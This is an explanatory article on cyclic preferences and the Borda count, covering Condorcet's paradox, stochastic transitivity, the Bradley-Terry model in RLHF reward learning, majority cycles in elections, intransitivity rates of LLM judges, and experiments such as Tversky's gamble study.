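# Cyclic human preferences and the Borda winner: choosing and learning when no ranking exists

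## What does it mean for preferences to have no underlying ranking?

Much of what we know about preferences comes from comparing options two at a time. A psychologist offers a volunteer two gambles and records which one they take, and a company training an AI system asks someone which of two answers to a question is better. Researchers usually then use the results to rank the options from best to worst. But sometimes people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are cyclic, so no ranking agrees with all of them. The Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 how majority voting can produce such cycles, and researchers have since reported cycles in choices between gambles, in e-sports and in animal dominance contests, though not every report has held up. People can still choose a best option using the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it wins on average against the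 others.

### Four options and a circle

People do not answer the same question the same way every time, and different people answer it differently, so the basic quantity is a probability. The preference probability p(i,j) is the chance that someone who compares options i and j chooses i. One of the two has to win, so p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1. The preference matrix is the table of these numbers for every pair in a set of options. For the four options A, B, C and D, let it be this one, where each entry gives the chance that the option on the left wins against the option at the top:

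| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| **B** | 0.40 | – | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **C** | 0.55 | 0.30 | – | 0.70 |
| **D** | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | – |

Preferences are transitive if, for any three options A, B and C, preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. The preferences here are not transitive, because A beats B with probability 0.60 and B beats C with probability 0.70, but C beats A with probability 0.55. They form a cycle, a chain of preferences that returns to its start.

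D loses to all three others, so it belongs at the bottom. Whichever of A, B and C a ranking puts highest, one of the other two beats it, so each of the 24 possible orders contradicts at least one comparison. The order A, B, C, D contradicts only the narrow preference for C over A, but B, C, A, D and C, A, B, D also contradict only one comparison each, so counting contradictions doesn't single out one order. For the same reason that no ranking fits, there is no Condorcet winner, an option that wins against each other option more than half the time.

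How common such tables are is disputed. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, remark that a ranking consistent with all the preference probabilities rarely exists in reality. They illustrate this with basketball teams that beat one another in a cycle, but they don't count how often such cases occur, so the remark is more a reason not to assume a ranking than a finding about how often one is missing.

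### Whose preferences go in a circle?

A table like the one above can arise in different ways. It might describe a person whose own preferences cycle, so that on a single afternoon, with nothing changing in between, she would choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Nearly all theories of choice give each option a number for its worth to the person. Numbers have an order, so these theories could not represent her preferences.

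A group can have cyclic majority preferences even when each member has a consistent ranking. In Condorcet's example, three voters rank three options, from best to worst, as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that the same arithmetic applies to one person who answers on many occasions. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places on campus to meet. Over 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. The student begins to doubt her rationality, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. On any one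 day she ranks the places by distance, and the cycle appears only when the days are combined.

A simple check shows that the four-option table could describe a group of this harmless sort. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If everybody has a ranking, the three probabilities must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. In the table they add up to 1.85. The other triples pass as well, and for up to five options that guarantees that some mixture of rankings fits, as Regenwetter and colleagues note. In one such mixture, out of every 100 people, 45 rank the top three A, B, C, 25 rank them B, C, A, 15 rank them C, A, B, and 15 rank them C, B, A. Sixty of them then prefer A to B, 70 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A. D can be added to these rankings so that its probabilities match the table too. We therefore can't tell from the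 table alone whether anyone in the group has cyclic preferences.

The check can also fail when the majorities form a ranking. The student in the story considers switching to another adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majorities give the ranking A, B, C. But the sum for this adviser is 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 2.10, which is above the limit of 2, so no mixture of rankings produces those choices unless some of them were slips. A ranking of the majorities doesn't guarantee that each person has a ranking in their head, or vice versa.

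Noise can also make a ranking look like a cycle, because researchers have to estimate preference probabilities from a limited number of choices. If p(C,A) were 0.45 instead of 0.55, A, B, C, D would be a valid ranking. But in 20 comparisons of C with A, C would still win the majority about one time in four, and if the other pairs came out the right way round, the data would show a cycle that does not exist. This error is most likely when probabilities are near one half. Someone who tosses a coin for each of three pairs has eight equally likely sets of answers, of which six are transitive, according to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), an earlier paper by the same three psychologists. The other two are cyclic, so random answers look like cyclic preferences a quarter of the time.

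A study that finds no significant cycle has not shown that a ranking exists, because it may have had too few comparisons to detect one. For this reason, Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual test. It starts from the hypothesis that there is no ranking, and a researcher may conclude that there is one only when the data rule that hypothesis out.

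### What a hidden ranking would require

The condition in Toyoda's title, weak stochastic transitivity, is the weakest that guarantees a ranking. It holds if, for any three options A, B and C, p(A,C) is at least one half whenever p(A,B) and p(B,C) both are. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) states that the condition holds exactly when some ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with all the majorities. *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) gives a natural reading for a single person, who has one fixed ranking and sometimes answers wrongly, but on no pair more than half the time. The condition is the wrong test for the adviser who goes by distance, because her preferences shift and her answers contain no errors.

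Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that p(A,C) be at least 0.50 when p(A,B) and p(B,C) both are. Stricter versions also take the size of the majorities into account. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C), and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger. If p(A,B) is 0.60 and p(B,C) is 0.70, the minimum for p(A,C) is 0.50 under the weak condition, 0.60 under the moderate one and 0.70 under the strong one. The value in the table is 0.45, which fails all three.

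The strong version is equivalent to a more intuitive condition, which *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* credits to the psychologists Tversky and Russo. The condition is that which of two options does better must not depend on the opponent they face. The example violates it because A does better than B against D (0.90 versus 0.60), but B does better than A against C (0.70 versus 0.45).

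The Bradley-Terry model goes further and ties the probabilities to exact values. Each option i has a single score s(i), and the preference probability is a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j))))

In the Bradley-Terry model, an option has a 0.50 probability of being preferred to one with an equal score, about 0.73 if its score is 1 higher, and about 0.88 if it is 2 higher. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty lines of reasoning that lead to it, which partly explains why people use it by default. Because the scores form a ranking, any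 preferences that fit the model satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and therefore the two milder conditions.

### The sum around a cycle

There is a quick way to see how far a set of preferences is from having such scores. The odds of i over j are p(i,j) divided by p(j,i), and under the Bradley-Terry model the logarithm of the odds is just the difference in scores, s(i) − s(j). Going round from A to B to C and back to A, the differences cancel:

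(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0

The log-odds around any closed chain of options must therefore sum to zero. In the example they do not:

log(0.60/0.40) + log(0.70/0.30) + log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.405 + 0.847 + 0.201 ≈ 1.45

No choice of scores can fix this, because each option beats the next, which makes each of the three terms positive. The same is true of every cycle, so the model can't fit any preferences that contain one.

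The number 1.45 also measures how much more likely one circle of answers is than its reverse. If people answer each of the three pairs once, independently, the chance of getting A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.55, or 0.231. The chance of the reverse circle is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.45, or 0.054. The first circle is about 4.3 times as likely as the second, and 1.45 is the natural logarithm of that ratio. Under Bradley-Terry the two circles would be equally likely, a property that Hamilton and colleagues list as the product rule.

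A nonzero sum does not by itself prove a cycle. A, B and D have a ranking and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, yet their log-odds sum to about −1.39 around the loop. A beats B with probability 0.60, and B beats D with probability 0.60. Bradley-Terry scores that match those two probabilities would make A beat D with probability 0.69, but the table has 0.90. The model can therefore fail because there is no ranking or because there is a ranking whose gaps do not add up. It has little flexibility to fit either case, since four options have six separate preference probabilities and the model has only three independent score differences to fit them with. For ten options, there are 45 probabilities and nine independent score differences.

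### From comparisons to scores in AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main ways of training language models, uses scores of this kind. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use many such picks to train a reward model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, this is often a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the response's score. They adjust the reward model until the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the scores, makes the recorded picks as likely as possible. They then train the language model itself to produce responses that get high scores, usually with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this procedure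 assumes that the people comparing responses share one standard and that their disagreements are noise around it. If these people are more like the 100 people above, each with a consistent ranking of their own, the sum around the cycle is not zero, and no single score per response can fit their preferences, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes. The training still produces a score for every response, and so a ranking, which Halpern and colleagues trace back to the Borda count.

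## How can a group's preferences form a cycle, and how often do they?

The cycle among Condorcet's three voters is known as Condorcet's paradox. With the options named A, B and C, the voters' rankings are:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person 1** | A | B | C |
| **Person 2** | B | C | A |
| **Person 3** | C | A | B |

Every win is 2 to 1, but a different pair of people makes up each majority. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, Persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and Persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each person is outvoted exactly once.

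The three rankings don't need equal support to produce a cycle. If everyone in a large population holds one of these rankings, the majorities cycle whenever less than half the population holds each one, as Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. For example, if 45% hold the first ranking, 40% the second and 15% the third, A beats B with 60%, B beats C with 85%, and C beats A with 55%. If more than half hold the same ranking, their preference wins every comparison, so there is no cycle.

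### Which patterns can majorities produce?

Majority votes can produce any pattern of wins and losses among any number of options, even when every voter has a consistent ranking. David McGarvey proved this in 1953 with a construction that adds two voters for each win in the pattern. To make A beat B among four options, for example, one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other ranks them D, C, A, B. Both put A above B, but they disagree on the other five pairs, so their votes on those pairs cancel out.

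The four-option example has six pairs, so twelve such voters reproduce its pattern of wins, including the cycle. On each pair, two voters agree and the other ten split evenly, so every win is 7 to 5. The same method requires 90 voters for ten options.

The sizes of the wins are more constrained than their directions. If everyone has a ranking, the three probabilities around a cycle of three options add up to at most 2, as in the earlier check of the four-option table, so at least one of them must be two thirds or less. In Condorcet's example with three people, all three are exactly two thirds.

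### If every ranking were equally likely

McGarvey chose his voters' rankings to produce the result he wanted, so his proof doesn't show how often cycles arise by chance. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) explains that we can find out either by counting the cycles in past elections or by making an assumption about the voters and calculating. The usual assumption is the "impartial culture", in which each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely.

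With three voters and three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs in the 12 combinations where the voters hold either Condorcet's three rankings or the reverses of those three, in any order. If every combination is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%. It rises to about 8.8% as the number of voters grows.

That is well below the 25% that comes from tossing a coin for each pair. The reason is that a voter who ranks A first helps A against both B and C, so an option that wins one comparison is more likely to win the other. Across the six rankings, votes for A over B and votes for A over C have a correlation of 1/3. With many voters, the chance that A wins both comparisons is then

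1/4 + arcsin(1/3) / (2π) ≈ 0.304

Any of the three options could beat both others, so the chance of a Condorcet winner is 3 × 0.304, or about 91.2%. The remaining 8.8% is the chance of a cycle. With four options, the chance of no Condorcet winner is 17.5%. It is about 25% with five options and nearly half with ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

With more than three options, a group's preferences can contain a cycle even when there is a Condorcet winner. If D in the running example beat A, B and C instead of losing to them, D would be the Condorcet winner, but A, B and C would still form a cycle. A count of elections without a Condorcet winner therefore misses cycles among the losing candidates.

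Few people think the impartial culture describes real voters. It assumes that the population is evenly split between every pair of options, so chance alone decides which option wins a majority in a sample. Real populations lean one way or the other, and in a large sample even a small lean usually decides the majority. If 52% of a population prefer A to B, a random sample of 10,000 voters would put B ahead only about three times in 100,000. Whether a large electorate has a cycle therefore depends almost entirely on whether the population already has one. In 2003 Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman proved, for three options and very many voters, that any departure from the impartial culture makes cycles rarer, unless the population itself has cyclic majorities. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) likewise treats such models as a worst case, because they produce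 divided electorates more often than real politics does.

### Cycles in elections and surveys

Elections in which voters rank the candidates make it possible to check. The ballots show how every candidate would have done against every other, even if the official count used some other method. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four large collections of ranked ballots:

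| Collection | Number | No Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia | 328 | 0 | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) | 9 | 33 |

The averages for online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner. In the first three collections together, 16 of 1,936 elections (0.8%) had no Condorcet winner. Under the impartial culture model, 25% to 37% of elections with five to seven candidates would have none.

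Both American cases were close. In a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council, with roughly 10,000 voters, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. If eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had done the opposite, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 race for the Oakland school board, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The cycle would have disappeared if 24 of the voters who ranked Manigo above Hutchinson had reversed the two.

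The online polls gave very different results, but not all of the 26% without a Condorcet winner contain cycles. With a few dozen voters and nine options, exact ties are common, and an option that ties with another is not a Condorcet winner even if nothing beats it. Small polls are also closer to the impartial culture, because a few voters can decide each pair.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) lets us distinguish cycles from ties. Its "elections" are sets of rankings from many sources, including Formula 1 and the Tour de France. In 86% of them, one option beats all the others, and in another 8%, some option is unbeaten but tied. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to some other option. These elections must contain a cycle, because if you start with any option and keep moving to one that beats it, you will eventually run out of new options and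 return to an earlier one. For rankings of cities, one option beats all the others in 37% of elections and some option is unbeaten but tied in 28%, which leaves 35% with a cycle of this kind.

By contrast, majority cycles appear to be very rare in national politics. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) examined surveys of voters from 253 elections in 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them.

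Cycles are probably rarer in politics partly because voters often see parties as lying along a line, such as from left to right. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majorities can't cycle if every voter prefers parties nearer to their own position. In that case, nobody ranks the middle one of any three parties last. In Condorcet's example, A, B and C each come last for somebody, so the options can't be arranged on a line that meets Black's condition. Cities can be good in several unrelated ways, such as being cheap, safe or sunny, which may be why their rankings cycle so much more often. Responses from an AI system can also differ in unrelated ways, such as accuracy, tone and length, so the low rates in politics are weak evidence that preferences among responses rarely cycle.

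### Many responses and a few annotators

Elections have a handful of candidates and often thousands of voters. Feedback for AI has the opposite shape, since a language model can give an enormous number of responses to one prompt while only a few annotators compare any of them. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that in this situation a cycle is almost certain to exist. Their theorem assumes that each annotator has a strict ranking of all n responses, that the annotators draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, and that there are at least three annotators. The chance that the annotators' majorities contain at least one cycle is then at least

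1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Liu and colleagues prove this for two distributions. The first is the impartial culture, for which the same constants work for any number of annotators. The second is the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator fills in a ranking from the top, and the chance of picking a response next is proportional to its weight among those that are left. For this second version, the weights must stay between two fixed bounds, and the constants depend on those bounds and on the number of annotators.

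The number of responses grows in both versions. Splitting the responses into separate groups of three shows why this makes a cycle much more likely. With three annotators and equally likely rankings, each group has a 5.6% chance of containing a cycle, independently of the other groups. Thirty responses make ten groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%. The true chances are higher because cycles can also form among responses from different groups.

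With three responses and equally likely rankings, the chance of a cycle never rises above about 8.8%, however many annotators there are. In the Luce model, adding annotators can make cycles disappear. If responses i and j have weights w(i) and w(j), an annotator ranks i above j with probability w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The population therefore has no cycle. If the weights differ and the set of responses is fixed, a large enough panel of annotators will almost certainly rank the responses in order of weight.

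Under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues' theorem, a single score per response fits the population perfectly. The cycles arise because there are too few annotators for the number of responses. Their conclusion that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences therefore goes too far. The theorem is not evidence that real populations have cycles, though they may, as the population in Condorcet's example does.

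A set of 300 responses can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other one by majority vote. With three annotators and equally likely rankings, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so it takes four times as many responses to halve it. Liu and colleagues credit the exact rate for odd numbers of voters to *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) and show that nearly the same rate holds in the Luce model.

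### How often do AI judges go in circles?

Developers often ask a language model, instead of a person, which of two responses is better. Such AI judges are cheap enough to compare every pair, so several teams have measured how often they produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used four trios of models. For each trio, a judge compared all three pairs of answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested judges on questions that need long answers, asking about each pair three times and taking the majority verdict. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

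| Judge | Data | Violations of transitivity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | LFQA-HP-1M | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | LFQA-HP-1M | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | LFQA-HP-1M | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% | Tripathi and colleagues |
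| Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% | Tripathi and colleagues |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rates are not far below the 25% that coin tosses would give. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not distinguish better answers from worse ones, so its choices depended on irrelevant features, such as which answer came first. For GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. Both patterns suggest that many of these cycles come from noise in close comparisons rather than from stable cyclic preferences. The results for the two GPT models and the two Llama-3 models also suggest that stronger judges produce fewer cycles. All seven judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well have lower rates.

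The three sets of figures are not directly comparable. Tripathi and colleagues count a violation whenever a judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C, which could include ties. Jahan and colleagues compare A with B, then B with C, then C with A. They call a triple untestable if B wins or loses both of its comparisons, because the third comparison cannot then complete a cycle. If they leave such triples out of the total, a judge choosing at random would have a violation rate of 50% on their measure, not 25%.

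Cycles among individual answers also don't necessarily produce cycles among whole models. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, no three of the 20 models they tested formed a cycle. A few cycles appeared when they showed each pair only once, in random order, so the order of the answers caused some of the apparent cycles.

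A single judge can also produce a cycle by switching between several consistent orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model may do this, answering from different orderings on different occasions. Its pooled answers, like those of the adviser who always picked the nearest meeting place, can then cycle for the same reason that a group's do. The next section discusses whether individual people have cyclic preferences.

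### What human feedback data can show

None of the rates in the table describes people. LFQA-HP-1M contains 1.3 million human judgments, but its cycle rates are those of the three AI judges. Many of its human labels could not form a cycle because they come from scores, and such labels always fit a ranking even if the readers' preferences do not. The largest of its three sources, SHP-2, takes its preferences mainly from votes on sites such as Reddit. It records a comment as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has a higher score.

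Pásztor and colleagues came closer to measuring cycles in human preferences, though only by constructing a group. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a separate reward model for each quality, treated the five models as annotators, and took a majority vote between each pair of 20 responses to the same prompt. For 57% of prompts, the majority preferences contained a cycle. Each model scores every response and so ranks them consistently, which means the cycles come entirely from combining the rankings by majority vote, as in Condorcet's paradox. But the five "annotators" are criteria with equal votes, and a person who cared mostly about correctness would weigh them differently. The 57% is also much easier to reach than the rates for AI judges, because 20 responses contain 1,140 triples and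 one cycle among them is enough.

People who give feedback are inconsistent in other ways. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. The two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 19.9% of 683 pairs from the PRISM dataset and 35.7% of 673 pairs from the PluriHarms dataset. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is evidence of unstable or careless answers, but not of cycles, because each set of ratings puts the items in order. Disagreement between people is not a cycle either. If 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% the other, the data still fit a ranking.

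Direct comparisons allow cyclic answers, but most datasets of them have too few comparisons per prompt to reveal a cycle. A typical record contains a prompt, a response that someone chose and one they rejected. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million such pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. To reveal a cycle, a dataset needs at least three responses to the same prompt, with every pair of them compared. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, some ranking will fit whatever they answer. More prompts do not help, because comparing responses to one prompt gives no information about the order of responses to another.

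Even with all three pairs, a single answer to each could be noise. To show that a majority cycle exists in a population, researchers need many people's answers about the same three responses. For each majority in the running example to be two standard errors clear of a tie, they would need about 100 answers on A and B, where the preference probability is 0.60, 25 on B and C, where it is 0.70, and 400 on C and A, where it is 0.55. That is about 525 answers for one prompt, while many datasets collect just one per prompt. Asking each annotator to rank all three responses would be more efficient, since one ranking covers all three pairs. Rankings would hide any cycle in one person's preferences but, like ranked ballots, would still reveal a cycle in the group's.

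## Do individual people have cyclic preferences, or only noisy ones?

One person can produce a cycle in the same way as a group if she compares options on several attributes and lets the attributes outvote one another. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked people to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Suppose three candidates place as follows:

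| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| **Y** | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| **Z** | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Someone who always prefers the candidate who is better on two of the three attributes will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. This is Condorcet's paradox with attributes in place of voters. May found a cycle when he combined everyone's choices (recounted in Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani 2024, *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*). But combining the choices of people with different rankings can also produce a cycle, so May's result doesn't show that anyone used this rule.

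### Ignoring small differences, and avoiding regret

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people ignore differences that seem too small to matter. He tested the idea on five gambles, each of which pays a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing:

| Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
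| 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose someone takes the gamble with the bigger prize when the chances of winning differ by 2/24 or less, and the one with the better chance when they differ by more. She then prefers the $5.00 gamble to the $4.50 one, and the $4.50 gamble to the $4.00 one, because the chances in each pair differ by only 2/24. But she prefers the $4.00 gamble to the $5.00 one, because their chances differ by 4/24, so her preferences form a cycle. Tversky made small differences in probability easy to overlook by showing the chances as slices of a circle and the prizes as numbers.

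A person can also have cyclic preferences while weighing all the information about her options. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which, for gambles d steps apart in the table, the advantage of a bigger prize is d and the advantage of a better chance of winning is 0.4d². The person chooses the bigger prize when the gambles are one step apart (1 against 0.4) or two (2 against 1.6), but the better chance when they are three steps apart (3 against 3.6) or four (4 against 6.4), so her preferences cycle. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this way of comparing options guarantees transitive preferences only if the advantage on each attribute grows in proportion to the difference in that attribute.

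Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, explains cycles by what a person would miss out on. Suppose that someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, blue or green, and that three gambles pay as follows:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| **Q** | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| **R** | $30 | $10 | $20 |

If she chooses Q over P, she will miss out on $20 when the ball is green. If she chooses P, she will miss out on $10 when it is red and $10 when it is blue. Regret theory assumes that one large regret is worse than two small ones with the same total, so she prefers P to Q. For the same reason, she prefers Q to R and R to P. Yet each gamble pays $10, $20 or $30 with equal probability, so any theory that values each gamble on its own must value them equally. Someone who cared only about how often she came out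 ahead would have the opposite cycle, because Q pays more than P for two of the three colors.

### Is it irrational to have cyclic preferences?

Economists usually treat transitivity as part of rational choice. The best-known argument for this is the money pump, which the philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues published in 1955. It involves someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the better option. She owns C. A trader offers her B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent, then C for A and a cent. She accepts each trade and ends up with C again, three cents poorer, and the trader can start over.

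The main reply is that if she knows the trader will make all three offers, she can refuse the first trade, because her real choice is between keeping C for nothing and ending up with it after paying three cents. Her preferences between pairs of options don't oblige her to accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Defenders of the argument have answered with more elaborate schemes. In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described one that works even against someone who plans ahead. The dispute has continued, and *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that rationality requires transitivity in some cases but not all.

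Following a cycle is also sometimes advantageous. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) describes a broker who earns a reward if the portfolio she picks from a pair does better than the other. The favorite pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. The safe portfolio always pays $3 million. The long shot pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. The favorite beats the safe portfolio with probability 2/3, and the safe portfolio beats the long shot with the same probability. But the long shot beats the favorite with probability 5/9, because it wins whenever it pays $5 million and also when it pays $2 million and the favorite pays $1 million. A broker who relied on transitivity would pick the favorite over the long shot and lower her chance of a reward from 5/9 to 4/9.

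A defender of transitivity can answer that the broker wants the reward, and that her preferences about the chance of getting it are transitive. Her choices cycle only if we describe her options as portfolios. This answer preserves transitivity, but it doesn't help anyone rank the portfolios.

### Tversky's eight students

To find out whether anyone's preferences cycle, Tversky first gave 18 students a short test. They chose three times between each pair of neighboring gambles in his table, and three times between the $5.00 and $4.00 gambles. He invited back the eight who tended to choose the bigger prize between neighbors but the better chance of winning between the $5.00 and $4.00 gambles. Over five weekly sessions, these eight faced each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. After each session they played one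 of their chosen gambles for real money.

One student's answers show the pattern that Tversky was looking for. The figures are averages of the choice rates that Ranyard and colleagues reprint:

| Steps between the gambles | How often the student took the bigger prize |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 5% |

This student usually chose the bigger prize when the gambles were adjacent and the better chance of winning when they were further apart. The change was gradual, which fits weighing the advantages better than applying a sharp threshold.

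Tversky concluded that five of the eight had cycles that noise could not explain. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong statistical test. Tversky compared his results with a standard distribution, which assumes that the best-fitting probabilities could be slightly higher or lower and still be consistent with the hypothesis that the person has a ranking. But when a person's data contain a cycle, at least one of the best-fitting probabilities is exactly one half, which is the limit of what the hypothesis allows, so the standard distribution doesn't apply. With the correct distribution, only one student's cycles were statistically significant.

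Few people noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. They counted 110 studies published after the correction that still said Tversky had demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

They also accuse Tversky of cherry-picking his eight students. This is a fair objection to using his results to estimate how common cycles are, but a weaker one to using them to show that cycles exist. Tversky tested the eight again on new choices, and a student who passed the first test by luck would not have kept producing the same pattern.

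### Can changing rankings explain the cycles?

Both Tversky's test and the corrected one ask whether a person's majority choices form a ranking. As the adviser who always chose the nearest meeting place shows, a person can fail that test even if she has a perfectly good ranking every time she chooses. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore proposed a different test. For any three options x, y and z, they check whether

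p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1

Anyone who always chooses according to a ranking must satisfy this inequality, however often her ranking changes. Since p(x,z) = 1 − p(z,x), the inequality is equivalent to the earlier condition that the three probabilities around a cycle add up to at most 2.

The running example contains a cycle but still passes this test, since 0.60 + 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.85. If these were one person's choices, her preferences might be cyclic, or she might rank the options differently on different days.

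Tversky's student in the table above breaks the limit. Around the cycle of the $4.50, $4.25 and $4.00 gambles, the choice rates add to 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.60 = 2.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, someone whose true rates are within the limit could easily produce a result like that by chance (p = 0.25). Six of the eight students broke at least one of the 20 limits that apply to five gambles. The result was clearly significant for one of them (p = 0.01) and borderline for another (p = 0.05).

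Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students not selected for their earlier choices. Each made 818 choices, among three sets of five gambles and various distractors. The first set used Tversky's prizes, adjusted for inflation, the second had equal average payouts, and the third had prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Two of the 54 tests gave significant violations, no more than one would expect by chance if everyone had rankings. But both came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01, which chance doesn't explain well. That student may still have had a ranking. In the reanalysis by Ranyard and colleagues, the student's choices in the first set contain none of the majority cycles that Tversky's theory predicts.

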